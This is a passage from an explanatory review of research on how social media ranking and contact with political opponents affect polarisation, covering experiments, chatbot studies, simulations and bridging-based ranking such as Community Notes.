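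Effects that spread between people can be much larger than the direct effects on each person. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment with a message that let users tell their friends they had voted. The message produced about 60,000 additional votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. A trial that compared only individuals would have missed more than four fifths of the effect.

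Stray and colleagues expect something similar from better ranking. Less polarised users share less polarising posts, so their friends' feeds should improve too, and politicians and journalists might write differently if outrage were no longer rewarded. This is plausible, although the study of congressional candidates found that posters don't always follow the rewards. Effects can also shrink when everyone receives the treatment. If every feed hid insults, for instance, some people might invent politer insults that the software didn't recognise. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that such reactions can weaken an effect or even reverse it.

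The argument about scale therefore allows for a large effect but is not evidence of one, and Felton, writing about mental health, claims only that such an effect is possible. Felton recommends experiments that assign whole groups of connected people to the same condition. To study feelings about opponents, researchers might change the ranking for every user in some towns but not in others, then compare what people post as well as how they feel. This would change the audience for local politicians and newspapers, but barely affect the audience for national ones.

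Changing a whole country's feed at once would reach them too. Meta did something like this with its emergency measures in November 2020, but that was during a disputed election, when Americans had many other reasons to change how they felt about one another.

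## What happens when people meet opponents, hostile or calm

People who complain about anti-bubbles usually assume that meeting calm critics would benefit users. In the cycle lane dispute, a supporter of the lane who listens to the pharmacist explain her deliveries may come to like the objectors more, describe them more accurately as people who mostly worry about deliveries and rarely wish cyclists harm, or change his mind about the lane. Researchers often count all three as a fall in polarisation, but each can happen without the others. For example, the supporter could come to like the pharmacist but still be wrong about the other objectors and support the lane as strongly as before.

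### Reading the other side's posts

The best-known experiment on this subject appears in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), which reports whether people changed their minds, not whether they liked their opponents more. The researchers surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017 they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from the other side, but participants didn't know that when they agreed to follow it. They could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets.

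Republicans who got the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points (about 0.11 SD) on a seven-point scale of policy opinions. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change was not statistically significant.

Bail and colleagues also give a much larger estimate, 0.59 SD, for the 53 Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly. Most of the increase is arithmetic. The method assumes that the offer affected only those 53 people, out of 316 who received it, so they would have to move five or six times as far as the average to account for the whole group's shift. The Democrats' estimates grow in the same way, from −0.02 to −0.14 points, without becoming significant. The smaller figure for Republicans is therefore safer to use, and the larger one is weak evidence that people moved further right the more tweets they read.

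The tweets were probably unlike what a calm critic would write. The automated accounts picked them at random from the tweets of 4,176 politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and nonprofit groups. Bail and colleagues accept that such people are more polarised than ordinary voters, and that resentment of elites may have made the reaction worse. Readers also can't question an account that only retweets. But nobody had picked these tweets to provoke replies, so they weren't a typical anti-bubble either. Adding prominent opponents is the simplest remedy for a bubble, and it showed no benefit in this experiment.

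An experiment with news outlets had a more encouraging result. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) recruited 37,494 American Facebook users in early 2018. Levy invited a random third to subscribe to up to four conservative outlets, such as Fox News, and another third to subscribe to up to four liberal ones, such as MSNBC.

About half of those who got an offer subscribed to at least one outlet, though Levy paid nobody to do so. Two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey.

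People whom Levy offered news outlets from the other side were slightly less hostile to the opposing party than people offered outlets from their own. The difference was 0.03 SD among everyone who got an offer and 0.06 SD among those who subscribed because of it. On a feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 0.6 to 1 degree. Political opinions didn't change. Levy suggests that people learned some of the other side's reasons without finding them persuasive. That fits the results, since the largest effect was on how difficult people found it to see things from each party's point of view.

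People saw few extra opposing posts, partly because of Facebook's ranking. In the first two weeks, people offered opposing outlets saw 31 extra posts from them, about one in every 75 posts in their feeds. People offered outlets from their own side saw 64 extra posts. Some of the difference arose because people subscribed to fewer opposing outlets, but Levy attributes the largest part to the algorithm, which showed people fewer posts from an opposing outlet even after they had subscribed to it. The offer still raised visits to the opposing outlets' websites by 79%, so users weren't simply ignoring them.

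Levy estimates that a feed with equal amounts of news from each side would narrow the thermometer gap by almost 4 degrees, much more than the average change in the experiment. The later trial by Nyhan and colleagues gives reason to doubt this estimate, because Facebook users in it saw somewhat more posts from the other side and their feelings did not change.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* presents Levy's result as running counter to Bail's. They conflict less than that suggests, because Bail and colleagues reported a change in opinions and Levy reported a change in feelings. They disagree only about opinions, because Levy found no sign that people moved away from the side they were reading. Levy thinks opposing politicians may annoy people more than opposing news outlets do. Bail and colleagues also paid people to keep reading, whereas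 a conservative who can't stand MSNBC could turn down Levy's offer. A platform that inserted opponents into feeds without asking would lose the advantage of letting people decline.

### Talking to opponents

In a conversation, an opponent can respond to what the other person says. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about 12 minutes. In their first study, all 478 participants talked to an opponent about their idea of a perfect day, but the researchers told only some of them which party their partner supported. Those who were told rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer afterwards than those who weren't. Piccardi and colleagues raised ratings by about 2 degrees by moving hostile posts down people's feeds for a week.

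The second study, with 338 people, added political conversations. Some pairs explained what they liked about their own party, and others explained what they disliked about the opposing one. Talking about a perfect day again made people warmer, by 0.41 SD, but neither political topic had a significant effect. People who discussed their own party's strengths also felt less listened to. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the political conversations, but talking about a perfect day clearly improved people's feelings more.

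The largest improvement in feelings came from conversations in which people described a perfect day and mostly avoided politics. Describing a perfect day isn't criticism, so this result casts some doubt on the hope that calm critics will make people like their opponents.

In *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023) tested longer political conversations. They built a chat app and asked participants to discuss immigration or gun control with an anonymous supporter of the other party, exchanging 14 replies over a week. A comparison group wrote an essay on the same subject. The chats reduced polarisation by 0.22 SD on an index that combined feelings and opinions. The effect on opinions alone was statistically significant (0.19 SD), but the effect on feelings alone was not (0.14 SD).

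Neither Combs and colleagues nor Santoro and Broockman found strong evidence that discussing political disagreements makes people like the other side more. Party labels may matter. In the study by Combs and colleagues, feelings toward the other side improved by a barely significant 0.21 SD when the app correctly displayed the partner's party, and by only 0.05 SD when it displayed no party. A Democrat who enjoys a chat with a stranger has little reason to think better of Republicans unless she knows the stranger is one. But the study had too few participants to compare these versions precisely.

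They also found that people who became less polarised tended to have had more civil partners, particularly early in the conversation. They didn't control how civil anyone was, so open-minded people may have made their partners more civil. The main finding is also less certain than its size (0.22 SD) suggests. Lacko and Prošek (2025) reproduced the calculations, but when they used a different statistical method, an effect was more likely than no effect for only two of the results.

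### Changing only the opponent's manner

Researchers can instruct a chatbot to be courteous to half of the people it meets and curt to the rest, which would be hard to have volunteers do. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 Americans chat with what they knew was an AI. It argued against most participants' most extreme view on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns or energy. One version was firm and direct. Another acknowledged the person's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

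The AI's manner affected how people felt about humans who disagreed with them. On a feeling thermometer, people who talked to the courteous, questioning version rated such opponents 0.55 SD warmer than people who talked to the blunt one, and 0.23 SD warmer than people who had the firefighter chat. But both versions made people's opinions less extreme by about the same amount, a little under 0.3 SD compared with the control group. Courtesy didn't make the arguments more persuasive, although Nguyen's account of echo chambers suggests that a courteous outsider is harder to dismiss.

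These effects look larger than they are. Hruschka and Appel calculated them from the spread in how much people's answers changed rather than in the answers themselves, so they aren't directly comparable with those from other studies. Across all the groups, the average thermometer rating rose by only about 2 degrees.

The first of their two experiments also included a version that was courteous but asked no questions. It left people feeling warmer towards those who disagreed with them than the blunt version did, but no warmer than the control group. This matters for feeds because people can be courteous in a post but can't listen to whoever is reading it.

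It is less clear whether the blunt version did any harm. It did worse than the firefighter chat on the thermometer, but about as well on ratings of opponents' traits, such as selfishness and intelligence. Blunt argument is also much milder than the abuse people complain about on social media, and Piccardi and colleagues didn't test abuse from opponents separately either.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot in September 2025. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The version closest to a calm critic supported the other party and disagreed politely. People who talked to it felt 2.3 degrees warmer towards the other party than people who talked to a chatbot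 that supported their own party and agreed with them. That effect disappeared when the researchers included only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

An opponent who agreed with the participant raised warmth more, by 4.3 degrees. Kim and colleagues think surprise explains this. People already expect opponents to disagree, so a disagreement gives them no reason to revise their picture of the other party. The researchers add that an opponent can also surprise people by being more reasonable than expected. If so, calm critics might do the most good for users whose feeds have led them to expect abuse. The experiment didn't test this, because every version of the chatbot was civil.

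### Describing opponents more accurately

Researchers know least about whether contact gives people a more accurate picture of their opponents. Levy found no significant change in how far people thought the parties were from their own views. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who talked to an opponent who agreed with them came to think the other party was 11 points closer to their own position, though their own position didn't change. But the researchers didn't compare these beliefs with what the party's supporters thought.

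People can feel closer to their opponents and still be wrong about them. Suppose a Democrat thinks that 20% of Republicans share her view of tariffs, and the true figure is 31%. A chat that raises her estimate by 11 points corrects it. But if the true figure were 20%, the same chat would make her estimate wrong. An unusually agreeable opponent can mislead people about the other side, as the man in the screenshot does, but by making it look better than it is.

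People can also try to work out the other side's case themselves, as Mill recommended when real opponents are lacking. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 people, mostly students, argue for their own side or the opposing one on issues such as abortion. Some debated another participant by text chat, while others only wrote their arguments. Judges decided who had argued best and who was pretending. Someone who can fool the judges must know how believers defend the position, so the task comes close to testing whether people can describe their opponents' views accurately.

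Gamba and colleagues found that arguing the other side's case made people warmer towards those who disagreed with them and moved their own opinions towards the position they had defended. But participants who argued best or most convincingly didn't change more than the others, so the effort of preparing the case may matter more than the quality of the argument. The study didn't test whether the exercise made anyone better at describing opponents.

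This is also the closest any of these experiments came to testing argument quality, and the participants supplied the arguments themselves. None of the researchers varied the strength of opponents' arguments while keeping the tone the same. There is therefore little direct evidence for or against the claim that people need well-informed opponents, and not merely polite ones.

### How long the effects lasted

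Most of the improvements in feelings faded within weeks or months, at least where researchers checked:

| Contact | Last measurement | Feelings towards opponents by then |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous chatbot (Hruschka and Appel) | Straight after the chat | Warmer |
| Anonymous chats (Combs and colleagues) | Several days later | Warmer, but not significantly |
| Writing the other side's case (Gamba and colleagues) | 2 to 6 weeks later | No detectable effect |
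| Debating from the other side (Gamba and colleagues) | 2 to 6 weeks later | Warmer |
| Chatbot with a party (Kim and colleagues) | At least 4 weeks later | No significant effect |
| Opposing news outlets (Levy) | About 2 months after the offer | Slightly less hostile |
| Talking about a perfect day (Santoro and Broockman) | 3 months later | No effect |

There is at least one exception among ordinary conversations. *Bridging the divide*, from CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, reports an experiment in which talking to someone from the other side reduced affective polarisation, and the effect lasted at least three months. Participants expected these conversations to be uncomfortable but enjoyed them as much as conversations with people on their own side.

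The lasting effect of debating in the study by Gamba and colleagues is less certain. They ran the debates first and the writing sessions later instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other, and only 52 people did the writing. Changes in people's own opinions lasted in both groups.

Fading matters less for feeds than for single conversations because a feed can repeat the contact every day. Levy's participants were still subscribed to the opposing outlets when they answered the second survey, which may be why a tiny effect was still detectable. But the six-month Prosocial Ranking Challenge produced only small changes, which suggests that repetition doesn't guarantee a larger effect.

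### When friendly contact still divides people

Each of these experiments changed what its participants read or whom they talked to, but changed nothing for anyone else. Törnberg (2022), in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting*, simulated a whole society whose members start interacting with people far away. The society polarised, even when each interaction made the two people involved more alike.

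The explanation depends on local differences. Suppose that most supporters of both parties want cycle lanes in one town and oppose them in another. A voter in either town disagrees with the other party's supporters about taxes but agrees with many of them about cycling. Online, people spend more time with supporters of their own party from all over the country. If one party leans slightly towards cycle lanes, its supporters may gradually adopt that view everywhere, while the other party's supporters adopt the opposite one. Although each conversation brings two people's views closer together, neighbours from different parties end up agreeing about less. The same can happen with diet, music or religion, until you can guess most of a person's other views and habits from their party.

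Törnberg's simulated society can divide this way without bubbles. In the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), Törnberg compares the internet to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where boys form rival groups and end up at war. Farrell and Shalizi make a similar argument, that geography once kept dissatisfied people in small, separate groups.

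The simulation shows only that this could happen. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Törnberg describes the method as giving simulated people rules based on what researchers know about social identity and watching what happens to the whole society. Different rules could produce a different society. Even if the rules are right, sorting only makes people's differences line up with their party, and getting from there to dislike takes a further step.

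The model gives a reason not to add up the results of small experiments. A thousand friendly conversations could each bring two people closer while the network they belong to pulls the parties apart. The model also suggests that where a calm critic comes from matters. The pharmacist and the supporter of the cycle lane live in the same town, so they probably agree about the buses or the library closure, whatever their parties think. A polite stranger from the other end of the country may share none of these local opinions. None of these experiments compared nearby opponents with distant ones.

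## Ranking rules that could show better opponents

A feed can show the pharmacist's post to a supporter of the cycle lane, though it can't arrange a conversation between them. Many proposals for better ranking take the easier step of pushing hostile posts down. The posts that replace them may come from calm critics, allies or people selling products. Piccardi and colleagues slightly improved feelings about opponents this way, without looking for posts from better opponents to fill the gaps.

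### Asking users what they want to see

Engagement-based ranking uses people's reactions to estimate what they want. Milli and colleagues instead re-sorted the posts in their Twitter audit by whether users said they wanted to see similar posts. A yes scored 1, indifference 0 and a no −1. The researchers then built a new feed for each user from the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random.

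The new feeds were less hostile than Twitter's, mostly because they contained a smaller share of opponents than either the ranked or the chronological feed. They also contained a larger share of allies than either, so they recreated the filter bubble.

Milli and colleagues then tried a variant that subtracted half a point from the score of every hostile post. A hostile post that the user wanted scored 0.5, below a calm post that the user wanted (1) but above a calm post that left the user indifferent (0). Hostility therefore changed the order only among posts that the user wanted equally, and users still got as many posts they wanted as before.

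| | Twitter's ranking | Ranked by what users want | The same, with ties broken against hostile posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts, as a share of all posts | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Political posts hostile to the user's opponents | 34% | 33% | 17% |
| Feelings about opponents, compared with the chronological feed | −0.17 SD | −0.10 SD | +0.05 SD |

The variant also didn't add allies. It halved hostility towards opponents without satisfying users' stated wishes any less, which suggests that many people accept hostile posts without particularly wanting them and would be just as happy with something else.

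However, nobody scrolled through these feeds, which the researchers assembled afterwards from posts that users had rated one at a time. They had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of those. The variant could remove hostile posts from opponents, but there may have been few civil ones to replace them. A platform could search millions of posts, and its users might choose differently if given a better selection.

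Ranking posts by users' stated preferences may not show them better opponents. Milli and colleagues found that it strengthened bias towards the user's own political side. They contrast this with a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, in which engagement ranking favoured people of the user's own race or religion and ranking by stated preference reduced that bias. People may favour their own race or religion partly without thinking, but they seem to favour their own party even when they think about it.

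Platforms also rarely know what users want. Few people answer surveys or press "not interested", so a platform would have to predict most answers from the few it receives.

### Letting users set the values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets users say in general terms what their feed should favour. A language model labels each post for the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used in their audit of X. Users choose how much to amplify or dampen each value, and the software combines these weights with the labels to score and sort the posts.

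Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and dominance a weight of −1. If a furious post defending refugees is labelled 4 for caring and 1 for dominance, it scores 3. A courteous post about tax rates that expresses neither value scores 0, so it ranks lower. The values in a post are a poor guide to its tone, so this rule can move hostile posts up as well as down.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by values. In one experiment, they set the weights using a questionnaire about the values of each of 141 participants. In another, 250 participants moved the controls themselves and watched their feed change. Participants then saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed and had to pick the one ranked by values. They could, though combining more values made it harder.

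The two versions ordered posts very differently. Across 188 feeds, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between them was 0.06, which means they put any two posts in the same order about 53% of the time. Two unrelated rankings would agree 50% of the time.

The controls clearly have an effect, but the experiments tested whether people noticed it, not whether they saw better opponents. Participants often chose settings that matched their own values. Because values partly correlate with party, such a feed could easily become an echo chamber of values. A user who turns caring up and tradition down will stop seeing posts from many conservatives, including courteous ones. Users could instead turn up their opponents' values, but that takes unusual curiosity. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also discuss the risk of a platform or government using the same method to force its values on everyone.

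### Giving extreme accounts less weight

The "diversified extremity" feed that Brady's team tested on Bluesky ranks posts at least partly by who wrote them. Northwestern University says that it moves "super-posters" down, makes toxic posts less likely to appear and makes constructive dialogue more likely. Kellogg Insight says that it only turns down the accounts that engagement ranking usually overamplifies, and quotes Brady as saying that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself". Toxicity may therefore have fallen only because users saw less from a few people, as Kellogg Insight's description implies, or partly because the rule also ranked posts by their content.

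The simpler version could work well on its own. In the earlier example, the hostile 5% of opponents supply 68% of the opponents' posts on the screen, because they post more often and ranking favours what they post. A rule that cancels only the ranking advantage reduces their share to 34%. A rule that also gives each person an equal share of the space, however often they post, reduces it to 5% without needing software to judge anybody's tone.

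This is the most direct way to replace hostile opponents with ordinary ones, and in the trial it made feeds less toxic than engagement ranking did. But ordinary opponents aren't necessarily informed. Most people who object to the cycle lane have never counted deliveries, so a feed that represents them fairly will show the pharmacist about once in a thousand posts. The rule could also hide good critics who post often, such as a patient transport economist who posts thirty times a day.

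The team also didn't select for a range of political views. Bluesky leans left, so a representative feed there will still show a Democrat few Republicans. The feed also can't include people who never post. Brady thinks many stay quiet because the conversation "looks horrible out there", which fits what Oswald and colleagues found on Reddit. A calmer feed might draw them in, but only if the other people in the conversation have calmer feeds too, and the trial changed only 2,000 people's feeds.

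### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes, X's system for correcting misleading posts. Volunteers write notes, other volunteers rate them, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Twitter launched the system in 2021 as Birdwatch, with 1,000 people, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025).

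One of its makers explains in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that the team couldn't simply add up votes, partly because the data and code are public and people would try to manipulate the result. The software predicts each rating like this:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's shared approval + (rater's position × note's leaning)

The software estimates all of these numbers from the ratings. Nobody labels people as left or right, and the software gives two people similar positions if they have rated notes similarly. If only one camp likes a note, the software gives the note a strong leaning. The fitting also penalises high shared approval more heavily than a strong leaning, so a note gets credit mainly for approval that its leaning can't explain. X publishes the notes whose shared approval is high enough.

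The same method could rank posts. Suppose 80 supporters of the cycle lane, each with a position of −1, and 20 objectors, each at +1, rate four posts. The example leaves out the penalties and the first two terms, which don't affect the order.

| Post | Supporters who like it | Objectors who like it | Total likes | Shared approval | Lower of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supporter sneers at the man in the screenshot | 90% | 10% | 74 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
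| Someone proposes a loading bay round the corner | 60% | 60% | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The pharmacist gives her delivery count | 25% | 85% | 37 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| The man says injured cyclists have it coming | 0% | 40% | 8 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The sneer has a shared approval of 0.50 and a leaning of −0.40, which give 0.90 for supporters and 0.10 for objectors. It gets the most likes because supporters outnumber objectors, but the loading bay post has higher shared approval. If 800 more supporters with the same tastes joined, the sneer would gain 720 likes and the loading bay post only 480. Neither post's shared approval would change, which makes the method harder to manipulate than a vote.

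This simple version of shared approval averages the two sides' approval rates, so a one-sided post can still win. A post that every supporter and 30% of objectors like would score 0.65 and rank above the loading bay post. Ranking by the lower of the two rates, as in the last column, is stricter.

By either measure, the pharmacist's post rises from third place to second, and the post by the man in the screenshot stays last. Bridging can therefore help a calm critic rank above an ally's sneer. But the post about the loading bay, which most people on both sides already like, ranks first. If the platform also required approval from at least half of each side, neither the pharmacist's post nor the sneer would appear.

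A feed could also show more calm critics if it ranked posts by whether both sides found them informative, rather than whether both sides liked them. Community Notes asks raters whether a note is helpful, and people can find a correction helpful without enjoying it. A supporter who would never "like" the delivery count might still say they learned something from it.

### Bridging in real feeds

X began testing the idea on ordinary posts in June 2025. When a post's early likes suggested it might appeal to different sides, the company asked a small group of Community Notes contributors to rate it. Engadget's *X tests... centrism* lists possible answers such as "it makes a meaningful point", "it's funny" and "it doesn't interest me". X wanted to use the answers to develop an algorithm that finds posts liked by people with different views. X's Keith Coleman told Axios that the company's data showed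 "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues".

The pilot was still small in late July, when X thanked contributors in a post (The Express Tribune, *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts*). According to Social Media Today, X said the ratings wouldn't affect how many people saw a post but might later help "spotlight" posts with broad appeal. The pilot could therefore help X build a bridging algorithm, but it couldn't show how a bridging feed affects readers.

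The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested a rule called Diverse Approval. For 1,433 people, it replaced posts about political and social issues with others that both Democrats and Republicans would probably value. Stray and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rather than human raters to score each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat would find it, and again for an average Republican. Posts needed at least 3 on both scores, and the rule favoured those whose lower score was highest.

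A model can score a post without waiting for enough volunteers to rate it, by which time most people will have scrolled past. But the researchers hadn't systematically checked the model's scores against people's opinions. Diverse Approval had no significant effect on polarisation by itself, although the estimate was in the hoped-for direction. Bridging may have little effect, the model may have misjudged what partisans like, or the group may have been too small to show a modest benefit.

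Its replacement posts came largely from news outlets without a strong slant, civil society groups, state governors and members of Congress. These sources can be calm and informed, but a press release that pleases both parties is quite different from an opponent's best case against one of them.

Two other rules in the Challenge have "bridging" in their names, but they rank posts by signs of compassion, curiosity and reasoning in the text, not by estimated approval.

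A fourth rule, Challenging Stereotypes, came closest to searching for better opponents. It replaced the most political fifth of each person's feed with posts that contradict what people expect of the two parties. The instructions to its language model give examples such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans and a well-known liberal expressing scepticism about immigration. It also picked posts the user would probably disagree with, if they came from sources the user usually agreed with.

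Those last posts are a clever way to avoid the distrust that Nguyen describes. Supporters of the cycle lane who have learned to discount shopkeepers may still listen to a fellow cyclist who calmly argues that the next street would be better. But Challenging Stereotypes had no significant effect on polarisation, and its users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.064 SD). Stray and colleagues suggest that people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, or may have missed posts that the rule removed.

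### Bland posts and justified anger

Engadget's headline about "centrism" reflects a common objection to bridging, which is that favoring posts both sides like will promote non-political content, such as kitten pictures, over arguments, and platitudes over proposals. Diverse Approval avoided the first problem by replacing political posts only with other political posts, but that doesn't prevent political platitudes from ranking above proposals.

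The filters in Challenging Stereotypes excluded strongly partisan posts from either end of the spectrum, posts likely to provoke outrage, and very pessimistic posts. The partisanship filter could exclude posts by a courteous socialist or libertarian who meets every part of the definition of a calm critic, because it screens out strong opinions even when they are expressed politely.

Anger is a harder case because software can detect it but can't tell whether it is justified. Suppose a driver kills a cyclist on the shopping street, and her sister writes that the objectors cared more about parking than about the cyclist's life. A rule that ranks moral outrage lower will lower this post too, even if the sister has good reason to be furious. People with serious grievances are likely to sound angry, so such a rule may hide them more often than people who are comfortable with things as they are.

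Supporters of bridging reply that they don't want to remove conflict. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) makes this case for MySky, a Bluesky feed that ranks posts partly by whether they seem constructive. More than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026. The article says that anger and strong disagreement can be constructive, and distinguishes conflict that helps people relate across a difference from conflict that only provokes more reactions.

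That is a sensible distinction, but software may not be able to make it reliably. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for nuance because it mostly detected long comments, and they dropped another for profanity because it flagged too many constructive posts. Classifying the sister's post correctly would be much harder than detecting nuance or profanity.

DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, present MySky as a tool that lets users inspect and change their own feeds. A user who thinks the feed hides deserved anger can adjust it. That solves the problem for that reader but not for the sister, because other users' settings still determine who sees her post.

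### What a user can do alone

The simplest step is to use a chronological feed. In a 2026 American poll, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. The audits of X suggest that switching to a chronological feed removes a few hostile posts in every hundred. Switching is unlikely to change how users feel about opponents, since neither the Facebook trial nor the X trial found such an effect. It doesn't bring in calm critics either, as Milli and colleagues found almost none in the chronological feed.

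Switching also leaves a person following the same accounts, including those the ranked feed led them to. So it makes sense to prune the list, and hostile allies may be the best accounts to unfollow first. They wrote at least half of the hostile posts in the Twitter audit, and seeing more of their posts made people colder towards the other party in one of Piccardi and colleagues' experiments. Steve Rathje and colleagues tested a similar change in *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, and users who unfollowed hyperpartisan accounts came to feel warmer towards the other party.

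A second step is to choose some opponents to follow. Levy offered volunteers Facebook subscriptions to opposing news outlets, which they could decline or choose among, and they became very slightly less hostile to the other party. In the experiment by Bail and colleagues, a random stream of posts from opposing politicians and commentators moved Republicans further right. Someone looking for calm critics should probably choose particular writers and visit their pages directly, because Facebook showed Levy's participants few posts from the opposing outlets they had subscribed to.

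Not replying in anger is the most popular advice and has the least direct evidence. Epstein and colleagues suggest a link between arguing and unwelcome posts, which gives some reason to try it, as does X's admission about its reply predictor. But in the audit by Morosini and colleagues, left-leaning accounts got ranked feeds that were more toxic even though they never replied, so staying silent may stop a feed from getting worse without making it good. Tapping "not interested" looks more promising, given the heavy penalty in X's published weights. On YouTube, however, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, found that the same button prevented only a small share of unwanted recommendations. Its report, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), used data from thousands of YouTube users.

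Each of these steps requires users to give up something, even if it is only the pleasure of answering back. Users can also rely on someone else's ranking rule to do this, as MySky's users do, but only on a platform that allows it.

### What platforms have adopted, and the cost in engagement

The big platforms have used bridging mostly for fact-checks. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025 and soon began testing community notes with X's open-source technology, Axios reported. A note can correct a post by an opponent or an ally, but it doesn't change which opponents appear in the feed. Meta has also used approval from diverse groups as a signal for ranking comments, according to Stray and colleagues.

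In 2026, X changed its main feed to boost posts from a user's friends, whatever their tone, and its newer checks target provocation and insults, but neither change is designed to promote calm critics. No large platform appears to have made bridging, stated preference or user-set values the main rule for its feed. MySky exists because Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds.

The measured losses in engagement from these rules are small, though fear of such losses is the obvious explanation for why companies would avoid them. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the five rules together reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best one even for its own business.

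The five rules had different effects, however, which the averages don't show. Diverse Approval, the only rule that ranked by predicted approval from both parties, significantly reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two platforms. The extra time on X came from the other rules. Small changes per user also matter to a large company. If 100 million users each spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on its platform, it would lose more than 600,000 hours of attention daily.

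Across the five rules, users' ratings of their experiences also fell by 0.038 SD. Most of that drop came from Challenging Stereotypes and the rule that added news, which both brought in posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down didn't significantly lower ratings, and users of the feed that Brady's team designed enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. People seem to tolerate losing hostile posts better than seeing strangers with surprising opinions. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to add calm critics, since most of them will be strangers.

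All of these drawbacks appeared in trials that changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left the rest of the platform the same. If Clementson is right that people learn from ranking what to post, a rule that applied to everyone would also change what people post. The pharmacist might post her delivery count every month if she saw that supporters of the lane were reading it, but other people might learn to write platitudes that both sides applaud.
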